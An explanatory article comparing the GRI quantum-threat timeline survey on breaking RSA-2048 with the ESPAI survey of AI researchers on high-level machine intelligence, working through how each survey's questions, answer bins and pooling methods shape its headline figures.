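# Expert timeline surveys for quantum codebreaking and transformative AI compared

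## What the two kinds of survey ask experts to predict

In expert timeline surveys, quantum researchers estimate when a computer will be able to break the encryption behind web traffic, software updates and private messages. AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do essentially all human work. Both fields have run these surveys for years, and neither technology exists yet, as far as the public knows.

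The main quantum survey is the GRI survey, which the Canadian company evolutionQ has run every year since 2019 for the Global Risk Institute, a body that studies risk in the financial sector. In the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani), 26 experts estimated the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years, and their estimates averaged 28 to 49%. The AI counterpart is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which the pooled forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. Comparing these numbers requires knowing what event each group was predicting and what form its answers took.

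### Why a quantum computer would break RSA

RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, lets anyone use a public key to encrypt a message so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. The public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Whoever finds the primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, a common version, *N* is 2,048 binary digits long (about 617 decimal digits), and no published method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in a practical amount of time.

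Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. To factor *N*, the product of two secret primes, his algorithm uses a number *a* that shares no factor with *N*. When successive powers of *a* are divided by *N*, the remainders eventually repeat, with some period *r*. The number *a*^*r* − 1 is a multiple of *N*, and if *r* is even, it splits into (*a*^(*r*/2) − 1) times (*a*^(*r*/2) + 1). Each bracket usually shares one of the secret primes with *N*, and a shared factor is easy to find. With *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, the remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 before repeating, so *r* = 4. The brackets are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a 2048-bit *N*, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process many powers in superposition and use interference between them to extract *r*.

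The obstacle is that the hardware makes errors. A quantum bit, or qubit, can hold a superposition of 0 and 1, but contact with its surroundings degrades that state. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) illustrates the remedy with ordinary bits. If a 0 is stored as 000, a majority vote still recovers it after one bit flips, but not after two do. Correcting qubits is harder because they can also suffer a second kind of error, called a phase flip, and because nobody can simply copy a qubit's state, but the same principle applies. Engineers encode one reliable unit, called a logical qubit, in many error-prone hardware units, called physical qubits. Once the physical error rate falls below a threshold, adding physical qubits can make the logical qubit as reliable as one likes.

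*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attack on one widely used code would take at most 1,200 logical qubits. On superconducting hardware, that requires just under half a million physical qubits, or about 400 for each logical qubit. Researchers call such a calculation a resource estimate, and they call a machine that meets the requirement a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC.

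### High-level machine intelligence and its neighbors

AI has no single equivalent of the CRQC. ESPAI's main target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and includes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption." A second target, full automation of labor (FAOL), is the point at which unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

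Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a better-known term than HLMI but a less precise one. It usually means AI about as capable as skilled people across most intellectual work, and each survey that uses it needs its own definition. That is a much lower bar than HLMI's "every task," which includes plumbing and surgery. Someone can therefore expect AGI many years before HLMI without contradiction, and a headline that reports the HLMI date as the date of AGI confuses HLMI with an easier milestone.

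Unlike all of these, transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Its effect on society would rival that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Historians might need decades to agree that such a change had happened, so surveys ask about stand-ins like HLMI and leave readers to infer the link to social upheaval.

### Reading a forecast over time

Both surveys collect probabilities rather than single dates, which would not show how sure each expert is. *F*(*t*) is the probability an expert gives that the event will have happened by year *t*. It is cumulative, so it can only rise or stay level as *t* increases. For example, an expert might give 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The expert's median year is the year when *F* reaches 50%, here 2045. People often quote the median as "the prediction," although this expert thinks the event is as likely to happen after 2090 as by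 2030.

Surveys can ask experts for the probability at set years (a fixed-years question) or for the years at which the probability reaches set levels (a fixed-probabilities question). The GRI survey uses only fixed years, with horizons of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, and experts choose among seven likelihood bands from below 1% to above 99%. ESPAI gives each form to half its respondents. For HLMI in 2023, AI Impacts asked one half for the probability in 10, 20 and 40 years and the other half for the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90%. A perfectly consistent person's answers would give the same probability curve with either form.

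An expert's probability curve need not climb to 100%. One respondent to the 2024 GRI survey refused to go above 50% at any horizon, reasoning that within 20 to 25 years researchers would either have built the machine or have understood what stands in the way. The respondent could express that view in answer to a fixed-years question, but would have to answer "never" if asked for the year at which the chance reaches 90%.

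Pooling many experts' answers also requires a choice between the mean and the median. Suppose five experts put the probability of an event within ten years at 1, 4, 5, 30 and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean is 24%, almost all of it due to two people. The gap can be larger with dates. If the experts' median years are 2035, 2040, 2050, 2075 and 2500, the median of those years is 2050 and the mean is 2140. Grace and colleagues instead average the experts' whole probability curves and report the year at which the average curve crosses 50%. In general, that year matches neither the mean nor the median of the individual dates. Mosca and Piani also average probabilities, and warn that lopsided distributions and outliers can make such averages hard to interpret. All of these summaries are valid, but a mean from one field and a median from the other are different quantities.

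A single outcome also cannot show that a probability was right or wrong. An event that an expert gives a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. Once enough forecasts have come due, one can test a forecaster's calibration by checking whether events they gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. This test requires people to agree on whether each event happened.

### Would anyone know that it had happened?

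| | GRI survey | ESPAI, HLMI | ESPAI, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers |
| Stated condition | None | Science continues without major negative disruption | None |
| Natural test | Supply a new number, wait a day, multiply the factors | No agreed test | No agreed test |

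Mosca and Piani worded their question so that experts would all interpret it the same way. They explain that if they had asked when "useful" quantum computers would arrive, some respondents might have pictured a few dozen physical qubits doing a laboratory demonstration and others thousands of logical qubits doing something of commercial value. Asking about factoring a number within a day leaves far less room for interpretation. Finding the factors is hard, but any laptop can check them with one multiplication. A skeptic could generate a new RSA-2048 key pair, share only the public key, and see whether the correct prime factors are returned within 24 hours.

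Multiplying the factors shows that someone factored the number, but an observer would still need evidence that a quantum computer did it. The question also covers machines built in secret, and an intelligence agency with a working CRQC would have good reason to keep quiet. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* that most of the 22 experts who addressed covert research in the 2025 edition thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. The event is easy to verify for anyone the owner allows to test the machine.

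With HLMI, by contrast, two well-informed people could look at the same systems in the same year and disagree about whether the threshold had passed, without either being wrong about the technology. "Every task" has no finite list behind it, so a doubter can always name another task. "More cheaply" depends on wages and computing prices, which vary by country and by month. And because the definition requires only feasibility, HLMI could in principle arrive before any machine has done some of the tasks, and observers would have to argue over what engineers could have built. The wording of the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts 2022) is slightly inconsistent with that definition, since respondents estimate how likely it is that HLMI "exists."

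The respondents' answers suggest that the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. The pooled 2023 forecast gives FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, almost 70 years later than HLMI, even though the two seem to be nearly the same event, since jobs consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but their possible explanations include that some people counted physical work under occupations but not under tasks, or took FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines.

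### A condition on one side only

The HLMI question comes with an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." The resulting figure is a conditional probability, and anyone who wants the plain chance of HLMI by some year has to undo the condition:

P(HLMI by *t*) = P(HLMI by *t*, given no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(HLMI by *t*, given disruption) × P(disruption)

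A researcher might give 50% if science continues undisturbed and 10% if there is a major disruption, and put the chance of such a disruption at 20%. Their overall probability would then be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 42%. ESPAI does not collect the other two numbers, so readers cannot make this correction from the published answers. The wording also leaves respondents to decide what counts as a major disruption. A world war surely does, but a government ban on training large AI models might not.

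Quantum experts get no such instruction, so those who fear a recession, a collapse in funding or a loss of interest have to lower their estimates. Some respondents in 2024 listed economic conditions and shifting interest among the reasons a CRQC might take more than 30 years. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist at the University of Copenhagen, added that once the world has installed quantum-resistant encryption, sponsors will have much less reason to pay for a factoring machine. By that reasoning, a forecast alarming enough to speed up the switch becomes less likely to come true. Ten-year estimates from the GRI survey therefore account for such obstacles, while ten-year estimates for HLMI leave out the worst of them. Other things being equal, this makes AI look closer relative to quantum codebreaking than the experts may believe.

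### A precise question can still be the wrong one

Security planners care about factoring because it could expose encrypted data. In Mosca's rule of thumb for them, *x* is the number of years data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it will take to move to new encryption, and *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some data will be exposed too early, because an attacker can copy encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. For records that must stay private for ten years and a migration that takes seven, some secrets will come out too early if *z* is below 17.

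The GRI question measures *z* for one code, RSA, and one kind of attack. The internet also uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which rests on a different mathematical problem that Shor's algorithm also solves. Babbush and colleagues point out that elliptic-curve keys are almost ten times smaller than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer could break them. Ivezic, who runs a consulting firm in the field, puts the hardware requirement at roughly half that for RSA and warns that organizations relying on the survey may underestimate their exposure. In April 2026, Shaw, chief analyst at the research firm GQI, called the focus on RSA-2048 "materially misguided" and named 2032 as the most likely date for quantum attacks on stored data under 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption. The survey's 24-hour limit also excludes a quantum computer that needs a week per key, although such a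 machine could still read a stolen archive.

Mosca and Piani have kept the key question unchanged since 2019 so that readers can compare one year with the next. That is reasonable, but the figure has become a less complete guide to *z* because the question no longer covers the easier target. The AI surveys have a similar problem. Machines that did most office work and scientific research could transform an economy before HLMI was reached, because HLMI would also require robots that could do jobs such as wiring a new house. The HLMI date may therefore be too late a marker for anyone worried about transformative AI.

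No quantum survey covers another threat to deployed encryption, which is that AI models could find weaknesses in it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased AI models had turned up weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the discoveries to the models themselves. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings leave the new post-quantum standards intact.

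## How the quantum survey collects and averages its answers

Mosca and Piani's 2024 edition reports how many people chose each answer to the RSA-2048 question. Anyone can therefore redo the arithmetic that leads from 32 questionnaires to the edition's headline estimate, a 19 to 34% chance of a CRQC within ten years. Redoing it is useful because many readers will mistake that range for a margin of error.

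### From invitation to answer

Experts take part by invitation. Each year Mosca and Piani try to bring back the people who answered in 2019, to track how their views change, and they approach others from a list of more than a hundred prominent researchers. Some never reply, and others decline because of limited time or their employer's policies. The survey had 37 respondents in 2023, 32 in 2024, most of them at universities, and 26 in 2025. Mosca's company, which sells quantum-safe security products, gives the length of the list but not the number of invitations, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate.

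The online questionnaire should take less than half an hour. Besides the RSA-2048 question, it asks which kinds of hardware look most promising, what could delay a CRQC beyond 30 years and where funding is heading. Experts who are too busy to complete it may answer only the RSA-2048 question, in some cases by email. This keeps up the number of responses to the most important question, but leaves some forecasts unexplained.

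Survey answers also arrive over a period of time, and new results appear in the meantime. Most of the 2024 respondents had replied before researchers announced some significant results with trapped ions, one of the main types of quantum hardware. The gap between answering and publication mattered more in the 2025 edition, dated 9 March 2026. According to Ivezic, its respondents knew of Craig Gidney's May 2025 calculation that fewer than a million physical qubits could factor RSA-2048, down from 20 million in a 2019 estimate. They could not have known of a paper on a design called the Pinnacle Architecture, which appeared shortly after the survey closed and lowered the estimate to below 100,000 under aggressive assumptions.

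For the main question, respondents pick one of the seven likelihood bands, or bins, at each of the five horizons. The survey has no 25-year horizon because Mosca and Piani think forecasts that far ahead are too uncertain to justify finer intervals. Any 25-year values in their graphs are interpolated.

### Seven bins of unequal width

The bins are narrow at both ends of the scale and wide in the middle. To turn a verbal answer into a number, Mosca and Piani use the lowest and highest probabilities compatible with it:

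| Answer | Lowest value | Highest value | Ten-year answers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (below 1%) | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely (below 5%) | 1% | 5% | 11 |
| Unlikely (below 30%) | 5% | 30% | 7 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely (about 50%) | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely (above 70%) | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely (above 95%) | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely (above 99%) | 99% | 100% | 0 |

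They give two reasons for having so few bins and making them so uneven. One is that such forecasts are very uncertain. A 2024 respondent found the likelihood very hard to estimate because few engineering projects have overcome problems of similar difficulty, which leaves little to compare this one with. An exact percentage from someone in that position would suggest more knowledge than they have.

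The other reason comes from risk management. When the possible damage is very large, a rise in risk from below 1% to between 1 and 5% matters more to a planner than a rise from below 30% to between 30 and 35%. That is a good argument for narrow bins at the bottom of the scale, but averaging loses most of the detail they record. A respondent who moves from "below 1%" to "below 5%" may have raised their estimate fivefold or more, but this adds only an eighth of a percentage point to the upper average of 32 answers. Moving from "below 30%" to "about 50%" adds ten times as much. Planners who care about small risks of large damage would do better to look at the number of answers in each bin than at the average.

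The middle bin causes a different problem. Respondents see it described as "about 50%," and its range of 30 to 70% comes from the edges of the neighboring bins. No option fits well for someone who thinks the chance is 35%. Mosca and Piani acknowledge that someone whose estimate is around 25 to 35% could reasonably choose either "below 30%" or "about 50%," and could choose differently the next year. Switching from the lower bin to the middle one would raise that person's answer in the upper average from 30 to 70%, even if their estimate hadn't changed.

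To test how much the bins matter, Mosca and Piani invited respondents in 2024 to add exact percentages. Twelve did, and the other 20 gave only bins. Mosca and Piani plotted the exact figures beside the bins the same people had chosen, published the mean, median and quartiles of those figures, and recalculated the pooled forecast with exact figures wherever they had them. They do not treat the results as a main finding because the 12 volunteers cover a narrower range of views than the full panel. People willing to name an exact figure may also be more confident than those who are not.

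### Working the ten-year figure

The pooled forecast is a plain average in which every expert has equal weight. Taking the highest value in each bin and multiplying it by the number of people who chose that bin gives the upper figure for ten years:

(4×1 + 11×5 + 7×30 + 5×70 + 3×95 + 2×99 + 0×100) / 32 = 1,102 / 32 = 34.4%

The lowest values give the lower figure:

(4×0 + 11×1 + 7×5 + 5×30 + 3×70 + 2×95 + 0×99) / 32 = 596 / 32 = 18.6%

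Mosca and Piani call the upper figure the "optimistic" interpretation and the lower one the "pessimistic" interpretation. These labels make sense to someone trying to build the machine but are backwards for people with secrets to protect, as the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein pointed out in January 2025 in a mailing-list thread that began with Bashiri's *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (2025). "Upper" and "lower" avoid this problem. The word "conservative" caused similar confusion in the same thread. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, where Bashiri works, had published a "conservative estimate" that a CRQC would probably exist within 16 years. An Ericsson cryptographer took this to mean that people who are cautious about security should prepare for one by then, while cautious investors should not count on it. The agency had meant that a CRQC was highly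 probable by that date.

Both averages are higher than the corresponding median. When the 32 ten-year answers are ranked by size, the 16th and 17th both fall in the 5 to 30% bin, so the median is 5% if every answer takes the lowest value in its bin and 30% if every answer takes the highest. Fifteen people answered below 5%. Ten answered "about 50%" or higher, and they contribute 92% of the total behind the lower average and 76% of the total behind the upper one. Without those ten, the lower average would be 2% and the upper 12%.

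The contrast was sharper a year earlier. In the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, 20 of the 37 respondents put the ten-year chance below 5%, so the median was also below 5%, but the averages were 17% and 31%. Mosca and Piani, who also wrote that edition, warned that outliers tended to skew its averages, especially at five and ten years.

The average is still a reasonable summary. Someone who doesn't know which expert to trust could pick one at random and adopt that person's forecast. Before the pick, their probability of a CRQC within ten years would equal the panel's average. The median would ignore how high the high answers are, which matters to a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption, because a one-in-three chance that the worried experts are right is a good reason to act. But 19 to 34% is not the range in which most experts' opinions lie. In 2024,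 fewer than a quarter of them chose the bin that covers most of that range.

The same arithmetic, applied to the 2024 counts at every horizon, gives the following:

| Horizon | Lower average | Upper average | Median respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 14% | Below 1% |
| 10 years | 19% | 34% | 5 to 30% |
| 15 years | 39% | 62% | 30 to 70% |
| 20 years | 60% | 82% | 70 to 95% |
| 30 years | 77% | 92% | About 95% |

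The averages are far above the median respondent's answer at five years and below it at 30 years. A few people expect a CRQC very soon, which raises the five-year averages, and a few doubt that one will come even in 30 years, which lowers the 30-year averages. The pooled forecast therefore rises more slowly over time than a typical expert's forecast.

The pooled estimates leave an 8 to 23% probability that no CRQC will exist within 30 years. Mosca and Piani assign this remainder to an unlisted answer, "More than 30 years, if ever." The five answers don't distinguish an expert who expects a CRQC in 40 years from one who suspects that it is impossible, although some experts explain their views in comments.

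### What the range measures

The 16-point gap between the lower and upper averages comes entirely from the width of the bins, so it doesn't measure how much respondents disagree. If all 32 respondents had chosen "about 50%," the published range would have been 30 to 70%, even though they all gave the same answer. If half had chosen "below 1%" and half "above 99%," the range would have been 49.5 to 50.5%, despite their almost complete disagreement.

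Mosca and Piani write that the range reflects the width of the bins, and they refer readers to separate charts for the spread of opinion. They also plot a midpoint between the two averages but say that it should not be interpreted as a best estimate. They claim only that if every respondent had given an exact figure inside the bin they chose, the average of those figures would lie between the two ends of the range. The average could fall slightly outside the range if people's exact figures lie outside their bins, as when someone who thinks the chance is 33% chooses "below 30%."

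A wide range may therefore reflect which bins were popular more than how little the panel knows. In 2024 the range was widest at 15 years, at almost 24 points, and more than half of that came from the ten people who chose the middle bin, which is 40 points wide.

### The 2025 edition

The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, averaged 26 answers and gave lower and upper averages of 28% and 49% within ten years, and 51% and 70% within 15. Ivezic gives enough detail to reconstruct most of the ten-year answers. Seven people were below 5%, six chose the 5 to 30% bin, seven said "about 50%," four said "likely," and one person chose each of the top two bins. These counts are consistent with the published range, since they give a lower average of just under 28% and an upper average of 48 to 49%, depending on how the seven lowest answers divide between the bottom two bins.

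Many readers will want a date from these figures, and the usual one is the point at which the pooled forecast passes 50%. If the probability rises in a straight line between the ten-year and 15-year horizons, the crossing points are:

Upper average: 10 + 5 × (50 − 49) / (70 − 49) = 10.2 years

Lower average: 10 + 5 × (50 − 28) / (51 − 28) = 14.8 years

Counting from March 2026, the estimate crosses 50% between 2036 and about the start of 2041. The respondents answered before March 2026, so the true window is somewhat earlier. The straight line is an assumption, but it matters little here because any steadily rising curve through the same points would also cross 50% between 10 and 15 years.

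The individual answers give much the same result as the averages. Half of the 26 respondents put the chance below 30% at ten years, so their 50% points must be more than ten years away. At 15 years, 15 of the 26 said "likely" or higher, so their 50% points must come before then. The median expert's 50% point therefore falls in or very close to the range of roughly 10 to 15 years. This agreement is reassuring because the averages at ten years depend so heavily on a minority. The range summarizes the 2025 edition better than any single percentage in it.

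### Could two or three people explain the jump?

The upper ten-year average rose from 34% to 49% in one edition. Ivezic objects that with a panel of 26 and such wide bins, two or three people changing bins "can produce headline-grabbing changes," and that it is hard to tell a real shift in opinion from noise.

The same commentary wrongly reports that the lower average doubled, "from 14% to 28%." Mosca and Piani's summary of the 2024 edition gives the lower ten-year figure as about 19%, which matches the 18.6% calculated from the raw counts. The error may have come from the 14% in their summary, which is the upper figure for five years. The lower average actually rose by about 9 points, which is still a large change.

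A small error in the 2024 edition shows that moving one person's answer between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" changes the upper average by less than a percentage point. For the five-year horizon, the main text lists four people at "very unlikely" and seven at "unlikely," while the appendix lists five and six. The appendix counts give an upper average of 14.3%, which matches the published 14%, while the main-text counts would give 15.1%.

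With 26 respondents, each answer counts for a little more. The largest step between neighboring bins in the upper average is from "below 30%" to "about 50%," which raises one person's value by 40 points and the average by 40/26, or 1.5 points. Three people making that move would add 4.6 points, less than a third of the jump, and it would take ten to produce all of it. The objection therefore fails if taken literally, since even three people moving from the bottom bin to the top would raise the average by only 11.4 points.

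In 2024, 15 of 32 respondents put the chance of quantum codebreaking within ten years below 5%. The same share of the 26-person panel in 2025 would be about 12 people, but only seven gave that answer. Nearly all of the difference was in answers of "about 50%" or higher. The whole jump is thus equivalent to about five people answering "about 50%" or "likely" where the 2024 proportions would have put them below 5%. Five people is a small number on which to base a claim that the field has changed its mind.

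The average could also have risen without anyone changing their answer, because the panel itself changed. If the six most skeptical respondents of 2024 had dropped out and everyone else had repeated their previous answers, the upper average would have risen from 34% to 42%, which is half of the jump. New recruits more confident than the people they replaced could account for more of it.

Sampling error gives another rough check. If each panel were a random draw from a large population of experts, the standard error of the upper ten-year average would be about 6 points in 2024 and 7 points in 2025, and the standard error of the difference would be almost 10 points. Even if opinion in the field had not moved, a gap of about 15 points in either direction would then appear about one time in eight. The panels are not random draws, and their shared members should make the real comparison somewhat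 less noisy. Still, the calculation supports Ivezic's broader point that the jump alone is weak evidence of a change in expert opinion. Other evidence, such as the drop in hardware estimates that respondents themselves cited, could strengthen the case for a change.

Mosca and Piani raised most of these problems themselves. In 2024 they warned that with a small panel and coarse bins, the results can fluctuate noticeably when a few people change their answers slightly. They added that a change in who responds can substantially affect the averages, and that an average is not necessarily the best estimate. Their main safeguard is to repeat the analysis for people who have answered every edition. In 2023, the Global Risk Institute report showed a smaller delay in expectations among the 18 regulars than in the full panel, and it attributed part of the apparent delay to changes in membership.

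Following the same people removes one source of noise, but as people leave, each remaining person's indecision affects the average more. By 2024 only 14 of the regulars remained, so one person moving from "below 30%" to "about 50%" would raise the upper average by almost 3 percentage points. For that reason, Mosca and Piani also tracked a larger group that had answered every edition since 2022.

Their last caution would apply to a panel of any size. Many of the respondents are working on the machine whose arrival they are forecasting, and they learn about the obstacles as they go. An expert who learns that a problem can be solved, but will take eight years, might give lower odds of success within five years and higher odds within 15. A fall in the near-term figure can therefore reflect progress.

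## How AI researchers are asked and how their answers are pooled

The GRI survey depends on a few dozen invited specialists, whereas 2,778 AI researchers answered the 2023 round of ESPAI. With that many respondents, two or three people changing their minds cannot move the result, but the analyst's choices can. One later analyst moved the headline date from 2047 to 2073 without collecting any new answers.

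### Choosing people by what they publish

Earlier AI surveys were smaller and more haphazard. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups: the audiences of two conferences (one of them devoted to AGI), members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They got 170 answers, and the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040. That date isn't comparable with ESPAI's because Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than ESPAI's standard of every task.

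AI Impacts selected people to survey by their publication record instead of hand-picking them. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The 2022 round had covered only NeurIPS and ICML and drew 738 respondents. Authors from the four added venues held much the same views as the others, so adding those venues probably did little to change the result.

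This kind of rule prevents AI Impacts from favoring people whose opinions it already knows, and it lets any outsider see who was eligible. But the rule selects for research output, and someone with a single paper on image compression counts as much as someone who directs research at a leading lab. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill.

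The respondents answered between 5 and 24 October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The results came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025, so a citation to the journal version can make the forecasts look two years newer than they are.

No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. The HLMI question went to 1,714 people and the FAOL question to 774. Each respondent also estimated when AI would be able to do four narrower tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be fully automated. They then thought of a job they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that as well.

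The AI survey also randomly assigned each respondent either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions, and used the same form throughout to limit confusion. Because assignment was random, if two large groups give clearly different answers to two versions of a question, the version must be the cause. The GRI survey gives everyone the same wording, so Mosca and Piani cannot tell how much the wording affects their result.

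### Turning three answers into a curve

Each ESPAI respondent supplies three points on a probability curve. For example, someone in the fixed-probabilities half might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These are the median answers to the three questions in the raw data that *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulated for the AI Impacts website. An analyst can't tell from three points what this person thinks about year 12, or average them directly with the answers of someone who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years. To combine their answers, the analyst needs a complete curve for each person.

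Grace and colleagues drew the curves from the gamma family, which statisticians often use for waiting times. A gamma curve gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years as

*F*(*t*) = (1 / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*)) × ∫₀^*t* *s*^(*k*−1) e^(−*s*/θ) d*s*

The shape *k* controls how the curve bends, the scale θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. For each respondent, a computer looks for the *k* and θ that come closest to the three stated points, meaning those with the smallest value of

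(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

where *p*₁ is the probability at time *t*₁, and so on. For the median answers above, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years give 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years. That is a good fit.

The fit will not always be this good, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot match every set of three points. Adamczewski checked the fits and found that the typical one was acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to one. The fitting rule hardly penalizes this because it measures error in percentage points, and a miss of ten points counts no more here than it would between 50% and 60%.

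Another limitation of gamma curves is that they always rise to 100% eventually, so a respondent who suspects that HLMI will never arrive gets a curve on which it arrives very late.

These problems matter for individual respondents but hardly affect the pooled result. Adamczewski replaced the gamma family with proprietary curves that pass exactly through all three points, and separately tried a fitting rule that penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Neither change moved the pooled curve much. Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the effect is so small, but much of the reason is probably that most of the fits are acceptable.

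### Averaging the curves

Grace and colleagues then average the heights of all the individual curves at each year. In the 2023 survey, the average HLMI curve reached 10% at 2027 and 50% at 2047, while the average FAOL curve reached 10% at 2037 and 50% at 2116.

Averaging the years themselves would have been misleading, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. Among the half of respondents given fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Averaging probabilities limits how much any one respondent can shift the result, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

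The raw HLMI answers from the fixed-years half, which need no curve fitting, show how far apart the respondents were:

| Chance of HLMI within | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 20 years | 4% | 30% | 35% | 75% |
| 40 years | 10% | 50% | 55% | 95% |

The averages in this table are precise. About 850 people answered in this form, and their mean ten-year answer was 18%, so the standard error of that mean is at most 1.3 percentage points, however the answers were distributed. The equivalent figure for the upper ten-year average in the 2025 GRI survey was about 7 points. Both calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of their field.

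Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence interval around their average curve, and it is narrow for the same reason. It shows how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of AI authors. Readers may mistake it for the range of their opinions, which is much wider. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. People tend to make the opposite mistake with the GRI survey, taking a range for a margin of error.

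The respondents seem not to have known how divided they were. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much," while only 10% answered "a lot." But the middle 70% of answers to the 20-year question ranged from 4% to 75%, so many respondents must have been far from the typical view.

The table also shows the mean well above the median at ten years, as in the GRI survey. The pooled 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 is also due in large part to respondents who expected it very soon. Adamczewski found that the median is above the mean at later dates for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations, so here too the average curve rises more gradually than a typical respondent's.

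The average forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) may be close to almost no respondent's own answer. Adamczewski's charts of the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100 show one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average close to 50% mostly reflects the relative size of the two clusters.

### From 2047 to 2073 without a new answer

Adamczewski's preferred analysis shows the spread of opinion directly, as a shaded band that contains the middle half of the individual curves. It also puts the HLMI and FAOL answers into one pool, on the grounds that the two questions are nearly equivalent. And it replaces the mean curve with the median curve. The combined effect on the dates is large:

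| Answers and pooling method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL median here is 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the paper.)

Almost all of the 26-year change in the headline date comes from including the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski applied the new methods to each question separately, the 50% dates stayed close to the published ones. Switching from the mean to the median mainly affects the two ends of the curve. That is why the combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than HLMI alone does under the old method, even though half of the pooled answers are now about FAOL, which has later forecast dates. The gap between the 20% and 80% dates is 55 years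 under the median, compared with 79 years for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL under the mean.

Conveniently, the median gives the same curve whether an analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Individual curves never fall, so half of them are at 50% or above in 2073 exactly when half of the individual 50% dates are 2073 or earlier. The mean lacks this property, as the absurd averages of years above show. Even so, Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. As with the GRI answers, the median does not reflect how high the high estimates are.

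A more sophisticated method would take the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and it falls only to about 5% if the second forecaster's estimate drops tenfold to 0.1%. The geometric mean of the odds would give a probability of 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method would fix the ordinary average's insensitivity to changes in small probabilities, a weakness the GRI average shares.

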